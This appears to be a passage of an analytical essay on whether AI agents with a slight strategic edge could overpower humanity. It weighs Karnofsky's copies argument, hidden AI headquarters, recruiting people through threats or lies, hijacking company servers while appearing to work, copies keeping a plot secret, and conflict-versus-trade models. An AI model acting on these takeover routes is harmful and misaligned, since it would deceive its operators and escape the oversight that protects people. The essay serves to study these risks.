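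Whether a slightly superhuman agent is dangerous depends largely on how one reads the definition of "strategically superhuman". One reader objected that a clever agent on a laptop, with little money, would threaten nobody. The essay's author replied that such an agent would not be strategically superhuman, because the term covers what an agent can do in its actual situation, resources included. On this reading, any agent that qualifies already rivals the most capable human groups, so it is dangerous almost by definition. That leaves open how an agent with slightly better judgement and few resources would come to qualify. Even an agent that did qualify might lack a decisive strategic advantage over all groups combined.

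### Three hundred million copies

AI agents might not need better judgement than people to outcompete human institutions if there were enough of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems of human ability could overpower humanity if they worked together against it. He imagines a model that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer.

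Training such a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ calculations for training and 10¹⁴ per second for running one copy. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 317 million years), or roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and could look for ways to run on less hardware, until there were billions of them.

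The number of copies depends directly on these illustrative assumptions. If each copy needs ten times as much computation, there are only about 30 million. But with Karnofsky's original figures, computers that finished the training in 100 days could run nearly 1.2 billion copies at once.

As with RAND's cheap aircraft, the value of these numbers depends on how many can take part. Five billion working-age people outnumber 317 million copies by about 16 to one. To match all of them, each copy would have to be about 16 times as good as a person under the linear law, and about 250 times as good under the square law. But most people would not be in the fight. If ten million people defended the world's computer systems and every copy attacked them, the copies would outnumber the defenders 32 to one. The copies could all switch to this task because each can do any of the jobs, whereas a nurse can't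 become a security engineer overnight.

Putting more copies of an AI agent on the same target would bring diminishing returns. The thousandth copy to search a program for flaws will mostly find ones that other copies have already found, especially if they all search in the same way. The copies would gain more by spreading out over many targets.

### Copies that succeed or fail together

Copies of one model share its blind spots. The errors of different AI models on medical questions had an average correlation of 0.55, and copies of a single model are probably more alike. A 10% edge gives one agent a 52.4% chance of winning a single encounter. If AI agents' luck in contests with people were also correlated at 0.55, an unlimited number of copies would have only a 53% chance of winning most of their encounters, about the same as three independent agents.

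Copies of an agent can still be dangerous when their outcomes are correlated. Agents that won only 45% of their encounters would almost certainly lose a long series if the outcomes were independent, but would win it 43% of the time if the outcomes had a correlation of 0.55. Correlation can also hurt the defenders. If every bank and ministry uses the same model to watch for intruders, a trick that fools one will probably fool them all.

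Behaving identically would also help the copies keep a secret. If each of a million copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of giving a plot away, the plot would stay secret only 37% of the time. If they all behaved identically, the risk of exposure could remain close to one in a million. But investigators who caught one copy could study it and learn how to catch the others, much as Go players learned to beat every copy of KataGo with the same trick.

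Karnofsky also assumes that the copies would cooperate. Developers adapt a model to different jobs and customers, which may give its versions different aims. Even identical copies might each put their own task or survival first. Agents with a common aim would still have to divide the work and keep one another informed. Their ability to do this will probably improve gradually, so people may see small groups of agents acting together before large ones can.

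Such warnings may not be enough. Karnofsky compares the situation to a civil war, in which potential rebels avoid doomed attacks on the government until they see a chance to win together, then join in quickly. He similarly tells people who expect competing companies' AI systems to keep one another in check that a balance of power among the systems would not protect humans if they preferred to side with each other. That is true, but the argument then depends on cooperation between rival companies' systems, which is harder to assume than cooperation between copies of the same system.

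### Who controls the computers

AI agents run on machines that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would also be impossible to hide. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second could run ten copies if it wasted none of its capacity, so 317 million copies would need about 32 million chips. If each chip used a kilowatt, including cooling, the chips would draw about 32 gigawatts, roughly the output of 32 large nuclear reactors.

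Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down or attack the few sites that held most of the servers. Hostile agents would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could operate safely. They might recruit people to rent servers for them, using threats, lies or honest promises of better treatment after a takeover. They might also exploit security flaws to take over a company's servers while appearing to do the work it had given them. If they already operated drones or other weapons, they might be able to defend a site openly.

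A small hidden site would hold far fewer agents than Karnofsky's argument from numbers requires. With the same chips, a one-megawatt site could run about 10,000 copies, the workforce of a large company rather than a rival civilisation. The agents would have to expand about 30,000-fold, or run on much less power, to reach 300 million. Ten thousand expert hackers or weapons designers could still cause a catastrophe, but this would be a different danger from the one in his calculation.

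Shutting AI down also gets harder as people come to depend on it. A government that shut down every copy of a widely used model might disable hospitals, banks and its own air defences. Competition between states could make AI harder for anyone to shut down, since a government that feared sabotage would have reason to put its best AI in fortified sites with their own power supply.

Limiting the number of AI agents would not necessarily be safer. Karnofsky borrows Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world with plenty of computers but few AI agents running on them. One escaped agent could rent some of these computers, run copies of itself, and use their earnings to rent more. In a world already full of AI agents, an escaped agent would face more competition for computers and work.

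### Opponents with AI of their own

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that the relevant contest is between AI systems with long-term goals and people who use AI systems with short-term goals, rather than between AI and unaided humans. Short-term systems produce things that people can judge on delivery, such as software or a bridge design. Long-term systems pursue strategies that nobody can judge with confidence until years later. An example of such a contest is a company run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers.

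Barak and Edelman expect the all-AI company to have little or no advantage, because better reasoning brings diminishing returns as plans reach further ahead. In weather forecasting, for example, sophisticated models are much better than simple ones for the next few days, but beyond some point neither can beat the seasonal average. An AI chief executive's edge would therefore level off on the longest-range decisions, which distinguish a chief executive's job from an engineer's.

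Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on their army entrance tests. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors had scored 1.2 above. The company heads still earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers. This is weak evidence about AI, since it shows only whom companies choose from the human range, and none of those men could read every document in the company in a few hours.

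A good strategist also doesn't need to see years ahead, because a small edge in short-term decisions can add up even when unpredictability makes elaborate long-term plans useless. If forecasts are useful for only two weeks, an agent can revise its plan every two weeks, making 260 decisions in ten years. If it has a 52.4% chance of making the better choice each time, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a three in four chance of making the better choice in most of the 260 decisions.

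The human chief executive's role is a further difficulty, because an executive who approves everything the AI advisers suggest is effectively running an AI company. An executive who overrules them needs to be right more often than they are, and takes time to decide. Barak and Edelman answer that checking a good idea is easier than finding one. This is true of a mathematical proof and often of software, but much less true of a strategy whose results will take years to appear.

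### Stealing the winning strategy

The AI researcher Paul Christiano generalized the hope that people could keep up with AI into the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof about board games in which an extra move can never hurt. In such a game, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If they did, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

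The equivalent claim about AI is that people with equally capable AI can turn their resources into more money and influence just as well as a hostile agent can. They need not copy the agent's moves, as long as an equally good strategy is open to them. An agent that started with 1% of the world's resources would then probably end up with about 1%.

The assumption fails when the two sides differ in more than their resources. An engineered disease kills people but not software, so the threat of releasing one is more useful to an AI agent than to its human opponents. People can destroy a hostile agent only if they know that it exists and where it is running.

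To compete with a hostile AI agent, people also need AI that is as capable as the agent and acts in their interests. If their AI follows even mistaken instructions, it will waste some of its ability, but if it overrides those instructions for their own good, they have to trust that it has understood what they want. Some people may not try to compete at all, or may hand their resources to an AI system they wrongly trust.

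The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that even if people knew how to give AI the right goals, good values may be less competitive than "locust-like" ones, which favour growth and power for their own sake. Suppose people and a hostile agent both earn 10% a year on what they own, but people spend 30% of their earnings on living well while the agent reinvests everything. If the agent starts with 1% of all resources, it will own half after about 166 years. If AI makes the economy so productive that both sides earn 100% a year, this takes 28 years. The agent is no more capable than people in either case, and people could stop its share from growing by taxing its wealth, for as long as they were able to collect the taxes.

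Strategy-stealing can help AI agents as well. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* accepts that people might in principle keep ahead of AI by improving their institutions and tools, but points out that AI agents could adopt most of these improvements too, with a few exceptions such as brain implants.

### Cortés, Pizarro and other people's resources

An agent needs resources to carry out even a good strategy. One reader of the essay thought that an AI agent with $10 billion and better strategy than people could do a fair amount of damage, but doubted that it could do much more. Ten billion dollars is less than a ten-thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. But an agent that is good at building coalitions can use other people's resources. The usual historical precedent is the Spanish conquest of the Americas.

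Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. By 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlán, the capital of the Aztec Empire. Francisco Pizarro later overthrew the Inca Empire with a similarly small force. According to another Macmillan history, the emperor, Atahualpa, invited the Spaniards to meet him, and they ambushed and captured him, extorted an enormous ransom in gold and then executed him.

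People who see these events as a precedent for AI argue that weapons alone can't explain them. If Cortés had given his equipment to five hundred local warriors and gone home, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. The Spaniards also had experience from earlier conquests, while their opponents had never met such invaders and misjudged what they would dare to do. On this view, a small group of AI agents with somewhat better technology and a better understanding of people could take over without first becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined.

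Critics reply that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease. Smallpox killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlán in 1521, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives it as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy. Defenders of the precedent answer that even if disease destroyed nine-tenths of an empire's strength, an invader outmatched 10,000 to one would still have faced odds of 1,000 to one. But this assumes that strength falls in proportion to population. An empire that has lost many of its commanders and farmers may be unable to organise any defence.

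The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the early sixteenth century, usually with about a thousand men. He had no help from epidemics, and his opponents' weapons were closer to his own. But he took ports rather than whole empires, and Portuguese skill at sea probably gave him a large advantage in attacking them.

None of these cases shows what a 10% edge can do. Steel armour, horses and guns gave the Spaniards a large advantage over armies that had never faced them. Cortés had about six hundred men of his own, but his native allies made his side much bigger. The conquests are better evidence that a small outside force can win by exploiting divisions among its opponents. An AI agent might do the same, for example by offering one government help against another.

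Later events also suggest that surprise was important to the Spanish advantage. Inca forces did better in open battle once they had learned to fight cavalry, although by then they had lost most of their empire. Japan faced much stronger Western powers in the 1850s but had time to modernise its army and economy without losing its independence. People would have built and studied AI agents for years, so surprise might be harder for the agents to achieve, though they would have studied people too.

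### Whether conflict would pay

An agent that could take over might still do better by trading. War destroys things that the winner could have used, and the agent might lose. Suppose an agent controls half the world's resources, and a war would destroy a fifth of everything and give it a 60% chance of taking everything left. On average it would end up with 48% of what exists now, so it would do better to keep its 50%. Fighting would be the better choice only if its chance of winning were above 62.5%.

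Small agents have even more reason to avoid a fight. In Hirshleifer's model of repeated conflict, with a decisiveness parameter of 2, a side that fights 10% more effectively than its rival still shrinks every round unless it starts with more than about 45% of the resources. Wealth, national power and company revenue are distributed very unequally, but one party rarely holds most of the total. If the same is true of AI agents, they may have to go on bargaining with people and with each other under something like today's laws. Humans could then keep their property and legal rights even if they became the weaker party.

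War is more attractive to an agent that plans for centuries. The winner could rebuild what the war destroyed, so the damage would hardly matter, and fighting would be worthwhile at any chance of winning above 50%. An agent that expected people to catch up would also have reason to act before it lost its edge. Peaceful trade while an agent is weak is therefore poor evidence of what it would do once it was strong.

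An agreement would also need someone to enforce it. If AI agents owned most of the world's wealth but had no political rights, governments might tax or seize it, and the agents might arm themselves to prevent this. If the agents controlled the weapons, people would depend on their goodwill. Giving AI agents some legal rights early could weaken their motive to unite against humans, but it could also help them acquire the resources to do so. Compromise works best when power shifts slowly enough for both sides to renegotiate.

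### How much institutions slow things down

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by how quickly people and organisations change. For example, even if AI discovers promising drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find better ways to run them.

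Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Running an institution is at least as open-ended as research, so an agent's edge on benchmarks may not carry over.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important question is how much power a technology gives people, meaning the ability to change their surroundings. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that a long causal chain lies between an improvement in AI and its effects on society, which gives people several chances to intervene.

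The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage its risks by controlling it without also giving it safe goals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. AI has since matched a team of professional forecasters and outperformed expert persuaders in conversation, so the critics have the better case on these two skills. Neither result shows that institutions will adopt AI quickly or lose to it.

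Slow institutions protect people only from agents that need those institutions' cooperation. An agent that wants to sell a medicine has to wait for clinical trials, but one that wants to steal money or build a weapon does not. The same slowness delays defenders, who may need months to approve a new security system. Competition also pushes organisations to shorten their procedures, as Ukraine's army did with drones.

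Kapoor and colleagues want resilience to become central to managing AI risks. Against a slightly better opponent, resilience can stop one loss from making the next one more likely. A company with secure backups can lose its servers and restore them the next day, and a hospital with separate networks can lose one without losing the rest. The attacker may still win slightly more than half of its encounters, but each win gives it little it can use in the next.

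### The same 10% edge, with and without imitation

How much an AI agent gains from a slight edge depends heavily on whether its rivals can learn from it. Suppose an agent starts with 1% of the resources in an economy, and people with their own AI tools hold the other 99%. Each month the two sides compete for all the resources, and each wins a share proportional to its current resources multiplied by its skill. The agent begins 10% more skilful than its rivals, and luck plays no part.

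If the edge lasts, the agent's resources grow by 10% a month relative to everyone else's. If people instead learn enough from its methods to remove a tenth of the remaining edge each month, the edge halves about every six and a half months. The table shows the agent's share of the resources in each case.

| Time | Edge stays at 10% | Edge shrinks by a tenth each month |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
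| 1 year | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 2 years | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| 4 years | 49.5% | 2.6% |
| 6 years | 91% | 2.6% |
| 8 years | 99% | 2.6% |

The two cases differ only in how fast people are assumed to close the gap with the agent. They look much alike in the first year, but by the eighth the agent either holds nearly all the resources or has levelled off at less than 3% of them. People don't have to be especially quick. If they halve the agent's edge at least every 32 months or so, it never reaches half the resources.

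Starting resources matter much less when the edge lasts. An agent that began with a hundredth as much would need only about four more years to reach half the total. This is the best answer to the objection that strategy achieves little without resources, but it holds only if the agent can keep reinvesting at the same advantage and nobody shuts it out. People who noticed its share rising from 3% to 9% in a year might switch off its computers or refuse to trade with it.

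People can't shrink the agent's edge by copying it at a constant delay. If the agent becomes 10% more skilful every three months and people always match its skill three months later, its edge stays at 10% and it grows as in the middle column. To hold the agent to a few per cent, people would have to improve faster than it does, or its progress would have to slow down.
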